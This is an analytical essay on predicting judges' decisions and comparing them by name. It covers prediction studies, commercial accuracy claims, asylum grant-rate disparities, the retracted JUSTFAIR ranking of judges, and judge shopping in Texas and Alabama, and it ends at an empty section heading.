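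He scored the models with an F1 averaged equally over the three outcomes, which makes it hard to score well by favouring the most common one. Always guessing "mother" would be right 67% of the time but would score only 27%.

The best single-judge model, for a Lyon judge code-named Orillon, reached 92.85%, while the pooled model never exceeded 82.63%. Zambrano concludes that predicting a case means "learning the judge" as well as the law, and presents the result as support for legal realism.

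The 92.85% is the highest of 78 single-judge scores, which cover thirteen judges, three algorithms and two ways of balancing. It is based on 63 test rulings, of which the model got 60 right. With the other way of balancing, the same algorithm got 57 right for the same judge and its score fell to 86.54%. Such swings are normal for samples of this size. If all thirteen models had a true accuracy of 87% and were tested on 62 to 165 rulings each, at least one would score above 91% by luck about four times in five, even with only one attempt per model. Of the 78 scores, 26 were below that of the pooled model under the same settings.

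The two headline figures also come from different sets of rulings. Zambrano tested Orillon's model on Orillon's rulings and the pooled model on everyone else's, so a profile could look good just because the judge had easier cases. In the second half of the paper, he largely fixes this by testing every model on every judge's withheld rulings, which allows a comparison on the same cases. The table averages those results over the thirteen judges.

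| Algorithm | Judge's own model, average F1 | Pooled model on the same rulings, average F1 | Judges for whom their own model did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.6% | 79.2% | 13 of 13 |
| XGBoost | 81.9% | 78.8% | 9 of 13 |
| SVC | 83.3% | 77.5% | 9 of 13 |

(The published XGBoost results for one judge repeat the random forest's, so the XGBoost average uses that judge's score from elsewhere in the paper.)

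Models trained on a single judge's rulings scored higher than the pooled models in 31 of the 39 comparisons, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But their average lead was a little under five points, about half the gap between the headline figures. For Orillon, the judge behind the 92.85% figure, the pooled SVC model scored 88.59% and the judge's own model 86.54%. A random forest trained on the rulings of a judge in Besançon, in eastern France, scored 92.14% on the rulings of a judge on the island of Réunion, while the model trained on the Réunion judge's own rulings scored 84.68%.

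Zambrano also stresses that single-judge models tended to do worse on other judges' rulings. One SVC model scored 84% on its own judge's rulings and under 60% on those of a judge in Lyon. Differences between judges would produce this gap, but so would a model that had learned too much detail from a few hundred rulings, so the comparisons with the pooled model are better evidence that judges differ.

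### Siblings, panels and facts written afterwards

Even the comparison on the same rulings may favour the profiles. Siblings share a judgment and nearly the same facts, and presumably they usually end up living in the same place. Zambrano held back a fifth of the rulings, not a fifth of the cases, and describes no step to keep siblings together. Orillon's 311 rulings came from only 154 families. If the software divided them at random, a child in the test with one sibling had about an 80% chance that the sibling was in the training data, probably with the same outcome. The judge's own model could therefore score well by memorising families, while the pooled model could not, because it was not trained on any of Orillon's families. How much of the five points this explains is unknown. Keeping families together when dividing the data would show this, and so would a test closer to real use, in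 which the model trains on a judge's earlier years and forecasts the later ones.

A second difficulty is that Llama extracted the facts from the judgments. One question on the form, for example, is whether the father is a fit parent. A judge who has decided to place a child with the father is likely to describe him in a way that produces a "yes". Zambrano checked the extracted outcomes against 500 rulings that he had coded by hand, but he did not check the extracted facts.

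His own results suggest that this leak is limited. When he removed everything about the parents' behaviour, the scores hardly changed. When he removed the parents' requests and the child's wishes, the pooled random forest dropped from 0.79 to 0.61, and one judge's model from 0.81 to 0.51. The parents' requests are on file before the hearing, so a forecaster could legitimately use them. It is less clear whether a forecaster could use the child's wishes, because the judgment again gives the judge's summary of them.

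The parties' requests are strong predictors partly because French civil judges are not allowed to grant what nobody has asked for. If only one parent wants the child to live with them, the result is nearly settled, whoever the judge is. Such cases, which no client would pay to have predicted, may account for a good part of the pooled model's score of about 80%.

It is also unclear whose habits the models have learned. Three judges decide each French appeal, and the study sorts rulings by the one who presided. Most of the thirteen presiding judges sat in a single city, so their models could also reflect the views of regular colleagues, the practice of the local bar or the circumstances of local families. A pooled model for each court would be a fairer comparison than one for the whole country. The study makes it likely that knowing the presiding judge improves a forecast, by less than five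 points on average, in a field chosen because judges have unusual freedom there.

### The 86% claim

Commercial claims are bolder. Pre/Dicta claims 86% accuracy overall and 81% when the judge is new. Foley & Lardner note that the product is not meant for criminal cases or jury trials. Neither figure appears to be backed by a published method or an outside test, and neither comes with a base rate.

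The missing base rate is needed to work out how much the software improves on always guessing the usual outcome. If that guess is right in a share *B* of cases and the software is right in a share *A*, the software avoids a share (*A* − *B*) / (1 − *B*) of the guess's mistakes.

| How often the usual outcome occurs | Mistakes avoided at 86% accuracy | Mistakes avoided at 81% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
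| 55% | 69% | 58% |
| 69% | 55% | 39% |
| 80% | 30% | 5% |

The first row uses the denial rate of the two California judges in the company's launch example, and the second uses the share of Massachusetts patent motions that judges did not grant in full. If 80% of motions went the same way, forecasts for new judges that were 81% accurate would be almost no better than always guessing the more common outcome. The result could also change by several points depending on whether the company counts partial grants as wins, losses or neither.

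The company's 86% figure could still be true. The Supreme Court is hard to forecast because it takes disputed questions, whereas trial judges also hear many weak motions whose outcome is fairly predictable. Average accuracy across trial motions could therefore exceed anything researchers have achieved for the justices. An outside test would not be difficult. The company could deposit its forecasts with a third party on the day a motion is filed, and someone else could score them after the judges ruled and compare the result with the free guess. The report would also need to count motions that never reached a ruling because the parties settled.

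Taken at face value, the two figures give a rough measure of how much a judge's own past rulings add to a prediction, since a new judge has no record. The gap between them is five points, or three by the company's earlier account. This is close to the gain in Zambrano's study, although the two use different measures and neither number is well established.

### What a profile adds, and to which cases

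A gain of a few points is an average, and the gain varies a good deal across judges and cases. A profile should help most where decision-makers differ most, and add almost nothing where they mostly agree. In the Harris County bail court, magistrates were far more consistent individually than with one another, so a defence lawyer there would learn much more from the magistrate's name than a French family lawyer learns from the presiding judge's name. Models trained on asylum rulings also rely heavily on the judge's identity.

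The record also matters more for some people than for others. Stiglitz trained one version of the Supreme Court model with transcripts of the oral arguments and one without. The transcripts improved forecasts a great deal for Justices Jackson and Sotomayor, but hardly at all for Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett. So for Jackson and Sotomayor, the hearing provides a lot of information that is missing from the earlier record and the written filings.

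Accuracy also depends on the kind of case. Stiglitz's model was much less accurate on disputes about criminal procedure than on disputes about judicial power. It was right about 90% of the time on cases decided in June, when the Court usually issues its most contentious rulings. Stiglitz attributes this to the justices dividing along familiar lines in such cases. A term later, the four models that Stillwell and Harrington tested predicted familiar divisions in politically prominent cases and were often wrong. The two studies used different models and methods, so their results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a pattern that produces high average accuracy can fail in the cases people most want to predict.

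A good average is therefore of limited use to a client with a single case. The client needs a probability for that case from a calibrated forecaster. When a calibrated forecaster gives outcomes a 75% chance, about 75% of them occur. Stiglitz reports that the model is calibrated, and that most of its forecasts for the test term gave the petitioner a little better than an even chance. An honest forecast of a hard case will often be this close to even, which is much less marketable than 86%.

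A correct forecast of an easy case is weak evidence that a tool predicts well. In spring 2026 SCOTUSbot, an AI tool run by The Economist, predicted that the Trump administration would lose its attempt to restrict birthright citizenship. The administration did lose, but Feldman notes that a Washington Post analysis had rated its chances as extremely low before the hearing.

*Chatrie v. United States* was harder to predict. Police looking for a bank robber had used a warrant to get Google's location records for phones near the bank, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether this violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. Fourteen of the fifteen appeal judges had voted to let the evidence stand. After the hearing, the Associated Press reported that the justices seemed inclined to allow such warrants.

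*Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (National Law Review, 2026) describes a test run between that hearing and the ruling. Lawyers gave the same briefs, transcript and instructions to Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, LexisNexis' Protégé and Harvey, an AI platform for law firms. All three predicted that the Court would reverse. The Court later held, by 6–3, that obtaining the records was a search.

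The products did better than the press on the main question. But always guessing "reverse" would have given the same answer, and agreement among three language models is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent experts. The lawyers ran each product only once and acknowledge that a single case cannot show that a tool is reliable. None of the products predicted a 6–3 vote. Two forecast 5–4, with Justices Kavanaugh and Barrett both against Chatrie, and the third forecast 7–2, with both on his side. A lawyer deciding which justices to try to persuade would have received opposite forecasts for these two, and no overall accuracy figure could have shown which product to follow.

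## What does the public gain when decision-makers can be compared by name?

In the Harris County bail court, knowing the magistrate's name helps predict which defendants go free. A defence lawyer can use this, but it also means that the court treats similar defendants differently, which matters to everyone who depends on the court.

The principle at stake is that courts should treat like cases alike. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007), a study of US asylum decisions, opens with a 1940 statement to Congress by US Attorney General Robert Jackson. He called it "obviously repugnant to one's sense of justice" that a judgment should depend largely on which judge happened to hear the case.

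Checking this principle requires comparing many decisions by different people. A single ruling is not enough, because a judge who refuses asylum may give sensible reasons, and a colleague who would have granted it might have given equally sensible ones. Auerbach and Sobel (2026), in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, describe two ways to make the comparison. One is for an institution to give all its officials the same model cases, but these may not resemble real ones, and officials may behave differently when they know they are being tested. The other is to compare each official with colleagues on real cases, which is fair only if the colleagues faced similar ones.

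### What random assignment does

Assigning cases by lot gives judges a similar mix, even in features that no database records, such as how believable a witness is. Suppose two judges each receive 400 cases by lot in a court that grants 40% of claims. If they judged alike, their grant rates would differ by more than seven percentage points only about one time in twenty, so chance could not plausibly produce a gap of 30 points.

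Without random assignment, grant rates can point in the wrong direction. In this invented example, Judge A receives most of the weak claims:

| | Weak claims granted | Strong claims granted | All claims granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 60 of 300 (20%) | 72 of 100 (72%) | 132 of 400 (33%) |
| Judge B | 16 of 100 (16%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 196 of 400 (49%) |

A judge who hears a larger share of weak claims can look much harsher than a colleague overall, despite being more generous with both weak and strong claims. An analyst can correct for this only if the records show which claims were weak, and court data rarely do.

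### Asylum decisions in the United States

US immigration courts grant asylum to people with a well-founded fear of persecution in their home country. Judges within a court generally receive cases at random. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues analysed almost 80,000 decisions from 2000 to 2004 in seventeen busy courts and compared how judges in the same court ruled on applicants of the same nationality. Among the 23 Los Angeles judges who had each heard at least 50 Chinese applicants, grant rates for those applicants ranged from 9% to 81%. Among 23 Miami judges ruling on Colombians, the rates ranged from 5% to 88%. The researchers concluded that the most important moment in many asylum cases was when a clerk randomly chose who would decide.

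Later figures are similar. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that grant rates among New York judges ranged from 22.9% to 83.3% between 2007 and 2014. TRAC, a research centre that publishes a report on each immigration judge, found even wider gaps in its *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025). Over about six years, one San Francisco judge granted 4.8% of claims and another 97.1%. In New York the extremes were 2.6% and 92.4%. Luck cannot explain gaps this wide. TRAC normally profiles only judges with at least 100 decisions, and if a judge's true rate were 40%, chance would almost never move the rate on 100 decisions below 25% or above 55%.

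Timing could explain some of the difference between judges. TRAC's headline rate for each judge combines several years, during which the national grant rate fell from over 50% to 5.5%, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026). A judge who made most of their decisions in 2022 will therefore look more generous than an equally strict colleague who started in 2025. This matters more now because many judges are new. In the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years, 279 judges were dismissed or resigned, equal to 38% of those employed at the end of fiscal 2024.

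Denial rates also changed among the judges who stayed. TRAC identified 130 who decided asylum cases throughout the period from 2021 to 2026. Three-quarters of them denied a larger share of claims in 2026 than in 2021, and the increase averaged 33 percentage points. TRAC's reports show each judge's rate year by year. These yearly rates are a better guide than the combined figure to how a judge compares with colleagues or will rule next.

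Auerbach and Sobel argue that the earlier studies relied too heavily on random assignment. Some judges may receive more of certain cases, such as those involving children, and two judges who served at different times could never have drawn the same case. Some applicants also learn who their judge is before deciding whether to apply, so a judge's reputation can affect which claims that judge receives.

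Auerbach and Sobel therefore used only applications filed before a judge was involved. They counted each one under the first judge assigned, even if another judge finished the case. They then compared the first judge with one holding first hearings in the same court on the same day. Their data covered 92,218 applications filed in the sixteen busiest courts between May 2007 and September 2014.

This method removes much of the case-mix problem. Seven of the 20 busiest judges in New York had grant rates at least 22 points from the court's average, and six of them still stood out after the adjustment. Most of the others were within about four points of their colleagues on average, but those averages partly hid differences that cancelled out. For applicants with similar recorded characteristics, the typical gap was about 18 points, in one direction or the other. In Los Angeles, where judges granted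 far fewer claims, no judge's average gap reached ten points.

The difference between two judges' grant rates does not show how often they would disagree about the same case. Two judges who each grant half of their cases might agree on all cases, half of them or none. Auerbach and Sobel estimate that a second judge would have reached the same outcome 78% of the time. They assume that evidence missing from the database, such as the strength of an applicant's testimony, increases agreement between judges as much as the recorded facts do. Without that assumption, the figure could be anywhere from 63% to 88%. Auerbach and Sobel conclude that earlier condemnations of the courts were largely unsubstantiated.

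That conclusion seems too favorable to the courts. Even 88% agreement means that more than one application in ten would have ended differently before another judge, and 78% means more than one in five. The method also counts every unsuccessful application as the same outcome. About 60% of applications ended without a grant or a denial, for example because the applicant withdrew, so some of the measured agreement comes from cases in which no judge ruled on the claim. Still, the study shows that the extremes in TRAC's reports are a poor guide to a typical pair of judges.

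*Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* (2023), a machine-learning study, attributes 58.54% of the variability in asylum decisions to partisanship. This does not necessarily conflict with Auerbach and Sobel's result, because partisanship can explain most of the variability even if the variability is small.

### Is a difference between judges an injustice?

Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta (2025), in *When Fairness Isn't Statistical*, doubt that statistics can show whether judges are fair. They studied 59,112 Canadian refugee decisions from 1996 to 2022, with numbers in place of the judges' names. Grant rates ranged from 0% to 100%, but the cases did not appear to have reached judges at random. Children and LGBTQ claimants appeared disproportionately before three judges who had refused every claim in the data, compared with three more generous judges. The data also include only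 published decisions, so a judge with a rate of 0% may have granted claims in unpublished ones.

The researchers applied three methods to the same decisions. Simple counts showed large differences by judge, city and year. Software that grouped decisions by their wording also separated strict judges from generous ones, but it found no pattern by city or year. Models trained to predict outcomes relied heavily on the hearing date. Given only the judge's identity, they were right 73.2% of the time, while always guessing "refused" would have been right 72.9% of the time.

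This last result is less reassuring than it looks. A model given only the judge's identity will predict refusal both for a judge who grants 5% of claims and for one who grants 40%, because both refuse most claims. Its accuracy will therefore barely exceed that of always predicting refusal, even though the second judge's claimants are eight times as likely to succeed.

Barale and colleagues mainly argue that a disparity is unfair only if legally relevant differences between the cases cannot explain it. None of their methods could distinguish bias from lawful discretion, because none captured the judges' reasons.

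However, if every asylum claim has one right answer, then whenever two judges would decide the same claim differently, one of them is wrong. If judges would disagree about 22% of claims, as Auerbach and Sobel's main estimate implies, they must be wrong at least 11% of the time on average. The statistics don't identify which judge is wrong, so a very low or very high grant rate is a reason to read that judge's rulings but not proof of misconduct. If the law allows either answer, neither judge has made an error, but the outcome still depends on which judge the applicant is assigned.

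Agreement does not show that judges are right. If two judges each grant 50% of claims and decide independently, they will agree half the time. If they each grant 5.5%, the national rate in June 2026, they will agree about 90% of the time because both refuse almost everyone. A court can therefore become more consistent by becoming uniformly harsh. Auerbach and Sobel acknowledge that comparing colleagues cannot reveal a fault they all share. Comparing a court with its own past can at least show that something has changed, as TRAC's national figures do.

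Some remedies for inconsistency could also do more harm than the inconsistency itself. Stephen Legomsky, an immigration law scholar, responded to *Refugee Roulette* by warning against drastic measures and arguing that people must sometimes accept unequal outcomes, according to WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*. For example, ordering every judge to grant 40% of claims would make grant rates equal but force some judges to decide against the evidence.

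### A ranking of judges that its creators withdrew

Federal judges in the United States consult sentencing guidelines that recommend a range but do not bind them. The US Sentencing Commission publishes data on each sentence without naming the judge. Ciocanel, Topaz and colleagues (2020) worked out who the judges were and published the results in *JUSTFAIR*, a free database.

They first searched a second government database for a sentence with the same court, month, prison term, probation and fine. If exactly one matched, it gave them the case's docket number. They then looked up the case on PACER, where the title often includes the judge's initials. "DBH" in Maine, for instance, was Judge David Brock Hornby. Finally, they matched the initials to full names, mostly from Wikipedia. This linked nearly 600,000 of about 1.27 million sentences from 2001 to 2018 to a named judge.

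More than half the sentences are therefore missing, and probably not at random. If two offenders in the same court received identical sentences in the same month, neither had a unique match, so common sentences in busy courts are more likely to be missing. This could distort some judges' records more than others'.

In July 2021, several of the researchers used the database to name the "most discriminatory" federal judges. They reported that two judges in Pennsylvania and one in New Jersey gave Black and Hispanic defendants sentences twice as long as white defendants received. In August they withdrew all their findings about individual judges. The lead researcher, Christian Michael Smith, said that a judge who was "actually unproblematic" could have topped the list because of chance, missing data or hidden factors, according to *Authors of provocative paper retract judge-specific claims* (2021).

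The episode is the best evidence for the objection that tables shame people unfairly. A retraction may not reach everyone who saw the accusation, and the accusation harms a judge's reputation whether or not the sample was large enough. But the researchers withdrew the claims because outsiders could examine and criticise the work, which is harder when a company keeps its profiles private. A blog post on the correction, *"The most discriminatory federal judges" update* (2021), suggests publishing a small chart for each judge, with a dot for every defendant showing the actual sentence against the one a model predicts. This would help readers see whether a pattern rests on hundreds of cases or a handful.

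The broader finding held without the judges' names. Goldrosen, Smith and colleagues (2023) analysed 380,000 sentences in *Racial Disparities in Criminal Sentencing Vary Considerably across Federal Judges*. After accounting for case characteristics and district, they found that white defendants' sentences were on average 13% shorter than Black defendants'. Judges whose gap was one standard deviation above average, which is high but not extreme, gave Black defendants sentences 39% longer than white defendants'.

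Even if a court assigns its cases by lot, the average gap could partly reflect prosecutors' decisions or facts missing from the data. But those factors should affect the court's judges about equally, so they don't easily explain why some judges have much larger gaps than their colleagues.

### What happened when basketball referees' bias became news

Publishing a comparison can also change behaviour, as happened in the US National Basketball Association (NBA). Using game records beginning in 1991, the economists Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers compared the fouls that players received from mostly white and mostly Black refereeing crews. They found that referees called more fouls on players of the other race. The study became front-page news in May 2007, and the league's commissioner and several star players commented on it.

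*Awareness Reduces Racial Bias*, a later paper by Price, Wolfers and Devin Pope, compared games from two periods after the original study's data ended, one before the publicity and one after it. The bias persisted in the first period and disappeared in the second, which makes it less likely that it was already fading before the publicity.

The cause of the change is less certain. Brookings' summary of the paper attributes it to referees learning of their bias and correcting it. The paper also allows that players may have adjusted or that the league may have pressured referees. In any case, the publicity worked without a list of biased individuals, since the finding concerned the race of the crews. The researchers needed to know who had refereed each game, but they did not need to publish the names.

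Judges may respond to publicity differently from NBA referees. A referee's employer can review every call, and the referee has a new game a few days later. Federal judges have lifetime tenure, and a judge may not accept that two defendants were alike. The NBA result shows that publicity can reduce bias, but not that publishing a table of grant rates would have the same effect on judges.

### When are names needed?

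Data on whole courts can show a problem. Topaz, Ning and colleagues (2023), in *Federal criminal sentencing*, found unexplained differences in sentencing between minority and white defendants in 14 federal districts, but could not determine whether judges, prosecutors or defence lawyers were responsible. Court averages can also hide a problem. If half the judges in a court grant every claim and half grant none, the court has the same 50% grant rate as one in which every judge grants half.

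To find differences within a court, researchers need to know which decisions came from the same person, and a code shows that as well as a name does. Zambrano used code names for the judges in *The Judge Variable*, and Barale and colleagues used numbers instead of names. Both could still see how judges differed.

Names matter more to people who need to act on differences between judges. A lawyer with a hearing next month needs to know about the judge who will hold it, more than about the overall spread between judges. The *Immigration Judge Dashboard FAQ* from CGRS, a centre at the law school UC Law San Francisco, describes a tool that records the type of claim, the legal theory and the reason for any denial, as well as grant rates. A lawyer who sees that a judge often rejects claims for a particular reason can prepare evidence on that point. Some of the data come from lawyers who asked the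 centre for help, so the cases may be harder than average.

Journalists use named records to examine people who gain power. *Unconventional Judge Is Managing Trump's Court Deportation Blitz* (Castronuovo, 2026) used TRAC's data to report that Judge Riley had denied 81% of asylum claims in Cleveland. The average was about 75% for that court and 59% for the country. The Cleveland average is the fairer comparison because judges in the same court are more likely to have had similar cases. In France, the website SupraLegem published comparisons of named judges before the 2019 ban.

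Disciplinary bodies need names too, but the public does not have to see them. A chief judge or inspector could hold the key to the codes and read the rulings of anyone with an unusual record. That works only if people trust whoever holds the key. US immigration judges answer to the Attorney General, and the Trump administration has defended dismissing some of them by saying that judges under President Biden were too lenient, according to OPB's *U.S. has a quarter fewer immigration judges* (2026). Public records with names at least let outsiders check whether the dismissed judges had granted asylum more often than those who kept their jobs.

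Codes may also offer less protection than they seem to. The Sentencing Commission left judges' identities out of its data, yet the JUSTFAIR researchers used other public records to identify the judges in hundreds of thousands of cases. Where courts publish judgments with the judge's name, anyone with enough time or computing power can often match those judgments to the coded data.

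## Do judge profiles make it easier to pick a favourable court?

Litigants can also use judges' records to identify unusually strict or generous judges, then avoid them or seek them out. France's Constitutional Council took this concern into account when it approved the 2019 ban, according to McCann FitzGerald's *France Bans Analytics of Judges’ Decisions*. Choosing a judge in this way, known as judge shopping, is a form of forum shopping, which means filing in the most favourable court. A profile helps with either only when the litigant has some choice of judge or court.

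American procedure gives litigants several ways to influence which judge hears a case. Many federal trial courts split their territory into divisions, and some divisions have a single judge, so filing there determines who hears the case. Plaintiffs may have a choice of courts when suing a company that does business in many places. A plaintiff can often withdraw a new suit and file again in the hope of drawing a different judge. Some states also let a party reject a judge early in a case without proving bias. Patent applicants can similarly try to word an application so that it goes to a more generous group of examiners.

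### What the choice is worth

Suppose a plaintiff claims $10 million and will win all of it or nothing. The court has two judges who receive similar cases, and one grants such claims 30% of the time and the other 60%. If the court assigns cases at random, the plaintiff has a 45% chance of winning, so the claim is worth $4.5 million on average. If the plaintiff can choose the second judge, the chance rises to 60% and the claim's average value to $6 million. Choosing the judge therefore gains the plaintiff $1.5 million on average and costs the defendant the same amount.

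To gain that much, the plaintiff must be able to choose the judge and know which one is more generous. A plaintiff who can choose but has to guess will pick the right judge half the time, which brings the chance of winning back to 45%. If local gossip identifies the right judge nine times in ten, the chance is 57%, and a perfect profile would add only three more points, or $300,000. Profiles are therefore worth most where reputation is a poor guide.

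A partial choice helps the plaintiff less than a free one. If the judge is drawn at random but the plaintiff may withdraw once and draw again, the chance of success rises to 52.5%, which is half the gain from a free choice. If there is a third judge with a rate of 45%, a plaintiff who may reject one of the three also has a 52.5% chance. But if the defendant may reject one too, the plaintiff removes the strictest judge, the defendant removes the most generous, and the chance returns to 45%.

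The law review article *Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* (2026) proposes something close to this. It argues that too many litigants have learned the benefits of judge shopping for piecemeal reforms to end it, and that the only realistic solution may be to let both parties do some of it. The two rejections cancel out only if both sides know the judges. If the defendant has profiles and the plaintiff rejects a judge at random, the plaintiff's chance of a favourable judge falls to 37.5%. Under this remedy, wide access to profiles would make the system fairer.

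### Patent suits in Waco

Judge Albright, a former patent litigator, joined the federal court for the Western District of Texas in September 2018 and chose to sit in Waco, where he was the only judge. Patent owners can sue a company in any district where the company has a regular place of business, and this district includes Austin, where many technology companies have offices. Patent owners could therefore sue those companies in Waco, 100 miles away. In the year before he arrived, patent owners filed about three suits a quarter in Waco. In 2021 he received 932, or 23% of all patent suits in the country, according to Lex Machina's *Is this the end for Judge Alan Albright’s dominance* (2022).

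In *Welcome to Waco!*, Helmers and Love (2025) compared patent suits that plaintiffs could legally have filed in West Texas with suits that they could not. They estimate that over 33 months the judge's arrival drew 881 suits away from other courts and prompted 460 that nobody would otherwise have filed. Firms that enforce patents without making products filed 321 of the 460, at an estimated cost to defendants of at least $200 million. Cases before the judge were also more likely to settle without any ruling on whether the patent was valid or infringed.

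A surge in cases may also affect people with other cases in the same court. The article *Forum Crowding* cites a study of federal appeal judges who suddenly received many more cases from government agencies. The judges became more likely to uphold trial judges' rulings in unrelated cases.

Albright's procedures were the main attraction for patent owners, since results at trial were nearly even. His standard timetable set a trial about 18 months after the first case conference. The patent office's review board, which often cancels patents, takes about as long to reach a decision and commonly declines to examine a patent when a trial will come first. In his first three years, Albright also denied every motion that asked him to throw out a patent because its subject could not be patented. An owner with a weak patent could therefore press for a settlement before anyone tested the patent's validity.

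Analytics cannot have started the rush, because Albright had no record as a district judge when he took office. *Federal Judge Seeks Patent Cases* (Anderson and Gugliuzza, 2020) describes how he advertised his court to patent owners, including through talks to patent lawyers and comments to the press. He set out his timetable in a public order. Later plaintiffs may have checked the vendors' figures before filing, but by then patent lawyers already knew about Waco.

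Statistics on a named judge helped end the arrangement. Macfarlane credits Anderson and Gugliuzza's research with prompting two senators to complain to Chief Justice John Roberts in November 2021. Roberts called for a study, and the order for random assignment followed in July 2022.

Random assignment among twelve judges should give each about 8% of the cases, according to Goodwin's *The impact of new patent litigation assignments* (2023). Yet Lex Machina found that Albright received half of the district's new patent suits in the rest of 2022. Much of the gap probably comes from an exception for suits related to a case the judge already has. *Do Judicial Assignments Matter?* (Ganglmair, Helmers and Love, 2024) excluded these suits and found that his share of new Waco cases fell from 100% to 11%. New filings fell from 76 a month to 22. Two of the three researchers had funding from a trade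 association for technology companies, which are frequent defendants in these suits, but the fall is too large to depend on small choices of method.

Many plaintiffs went elsewhere. The neighbouring Eastern District of Texas received 1,245 new patent suits in 2025, nearly double the 2023 number, according to Finnegan's *East Texas Reclaims Its Patent Crown* (2026). One judge there, Rodney Gilstrap, received 19% of all new patent litigation in the country that year, according to RPX's *Judge Gilstrap Was Still on Top in 2025* (2026). Filings also rose nationally, so the Waco order does not explain the whole increase. Still, by the time Albright announced in April 2026 that he would leave the bench, judges in three other single-judge divisions in Texas were receiving more patent suits than he was, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Albright’s Exit to Reverberate Among Texas Patent Cases* (2026).

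### Suits against federal policies

A state that sues the federal government may file in any federal district within its borders, and the federal courts in Texas let it choose the division as well. *Brief of Professor Stephen I. Vladeck as Amicus Curiae*, filed in the Supreme Court in 2022, lists the twenty suits that Texas had brought against the Biden administration in federal courts in Texas, all in divisions with three judges or fewer. In each suit, the chance of drawing a judge appointed by a Democratic president was at most 5%. Texas filed five of the suits in Victoria, a small city whose only federal judge was a Trump appointee, and none in Austin, the state capital.

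Here too, the plaintiff didn't need analytics. The Texas courts publish orders stating what share of each division's cases goes to each judge, and anyone can look up who appointed a judge. Jonathan Mitchell, a lawyer who has brought many conservative challenges, said in The Texas Tribune's *Under Trump, Texas’ foot soldiers became federal judges* (2023) that both sides simply know where to sue. He said Democratic states can go to the Northern District of California, which has 22 Democratic appointees.

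Mitchell's comparison is only partly fair. Between 2017 and 2021, opponents of President Trump mostly filed in larger courts, while Victoria and Amarillo, another small Texas city, were the first and third most common venues for suits against Biden's policies, according to CBS News' *The courts where nationwide injunctions are originating*. A plaintiff in a large court knows the general leaning of its judges but not who will hear the case. This uncertainty matters less when nearly all the judges lean the same way, because random assignment may then not change the result.

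Small changes to a court's assignment order can send plaintiffs elsewhere. For some years Judge Reed O'Connor was the only district judge hearing cases in Wichita Falls, and in 2015 and 2016 he heard all five challenges that Texas filed there against the federal government. Then the court's chief judge began hearing 15% of the Wichita Falls cases. Texas filed its next two challenges in Fort Worth, where O'Connor also sat, and he heard both, according to The Texas Tribune. Plaintiffs can also create a link to the place they want, and a political scientist told ABA Journal that at least one nonprofit incorporated in Amarillo so that it could sue there.

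### The Judicial Conference policy

In March 2024 the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, recommended that courts choose a judge at random from the whole district whenever a civil suit seeks to block or compel state or federal action. Its committee reasoned that a nearby courthouse matters less when a ruling may affect an entire state or country, according to U.S. Courts' *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment* (2024). Courts may still send other suits to single-judge divisions, but separate guidance from the Conference suggests ways to make those assignments less predictable too, such as having the division's judge share cases with judges elsewhere.

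The Conference cannot make courts comply, as its committee acknowledged within days, according to ABA Journal's *U.S. courts clarify policy limiting 'judge shopping'*. Three Republican senators, including Mitch McConnell, the party's Senate leader, wrote to several chief judges to object that Congress had left the matter to the district courts. The Texas Tribune's *U.S. senators push to stop federal judge shopping* (2024) describes a bill by McConnell that would have limited injunctions to the parties or the judge's own territory and punished lawyers for judge shopping.

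KERA News' *North Texas federal court won't adopt guidelines to curb judge shopping* (2024) reported that the Northern District of Texas, which includes Amarillo, Fort Worth and Wichita Falls, declined the policy in a letter to the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer. Almost every other district was following the policy by 2025, and Vladeck told CBS News that there was really only one holdout. Massachusetts adopted a version in February 2025, weeks after a suit over President Trump's order on birthright citizenship was filed there. Its rule covers suits that seek to block or compel enforcement of a federal law nationwide, so plaintiffs who file such suits in Springfield or Worcester are no longer certain to draw one particular Democratic appointee.

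The federal court in northern Texas still assigned cases by division in September 2026, according to KERA News' *Fort Worth-based Chief Judge Reed O’Connor can heavily influence some federal policy* (2026). The federal government now files there itself. In May, Judge Mary McElroy in Rhode Island accused the Justice Department of taking a dispute about one of its investigations to a "distant forum that DOJ deems friendly", Balls & Strikes reported. Chief Judge Reed O'Connor receives only 5% of civil cases in Dallas under the court's *Special Order No. 3-359* (2026), so a plaintiff who wants him files in another division.

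Both political parties complain about judge shopping when the other one benefits. In July 2026 the Republican senator Eric Schmitt proposed a law that would require every district court to assign civil cases at random and publish its method, according to his office. Court observers doubt that the bill would make much difference, according to Law360's *GOP Bill To Curb Judge Shopping May Have Limited Effect*.

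### Withdrawing and filing again in Alabama

In April 2022 two groups of plaintiffs challenged an Alabama law that banned some gender-affirming treatment for minors. Lawyers wanted one of the cases to go to Judge Myron Thompson and marked it as related to a transgender rights case he had decided for the plaintiffs. Canadian Lawyer's *‘Judge shopping’ lands LGBTQ rights lawyers in hot water with Alabama judge* recounts that, after several transfers, the litigation reached Judge Liles Burke, a Trump appointee. The lawyers withdrew their suits, and one team then filed a new one, with different plaintiffs, in a neighbouring district.

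The court sent the new suit to Burke as well, and he blocked the law, although an appeal court later let it take effect. In October 2023 an inquiry by Alabama's federal judges found that 11 of 39 lawyers had engaged in judge shopping. Burke sanctioned three of them in February 2025, calling the refiling "a calculated effort to subvert the rule of law", according to 1819 News. They appealed. Law360's *Carl Charles, et al v. Attorney General, State of Alabama, et al* reports that in January 2026 two of them argued that the judges were trying to "rewrite" the federal rules of procedure, which generally let a plaintiff withdraw a suit before the defendant has answered it.

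The lawyers seem to have relied on two facts, the president who appointed Burke and one earlier ruling by Thompson. They were wrong about Burke. A statistical model might have made the same mistake, since some, such as Pre/Dicta, include judges' political affiliation in their data. The lawyers also gained nothing, because the court gave the new suit to the judge they had tried to avoid. Texas filed only once each time, was far more certain which judge it would get, and broke no rule.

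### What profiles add to reputation

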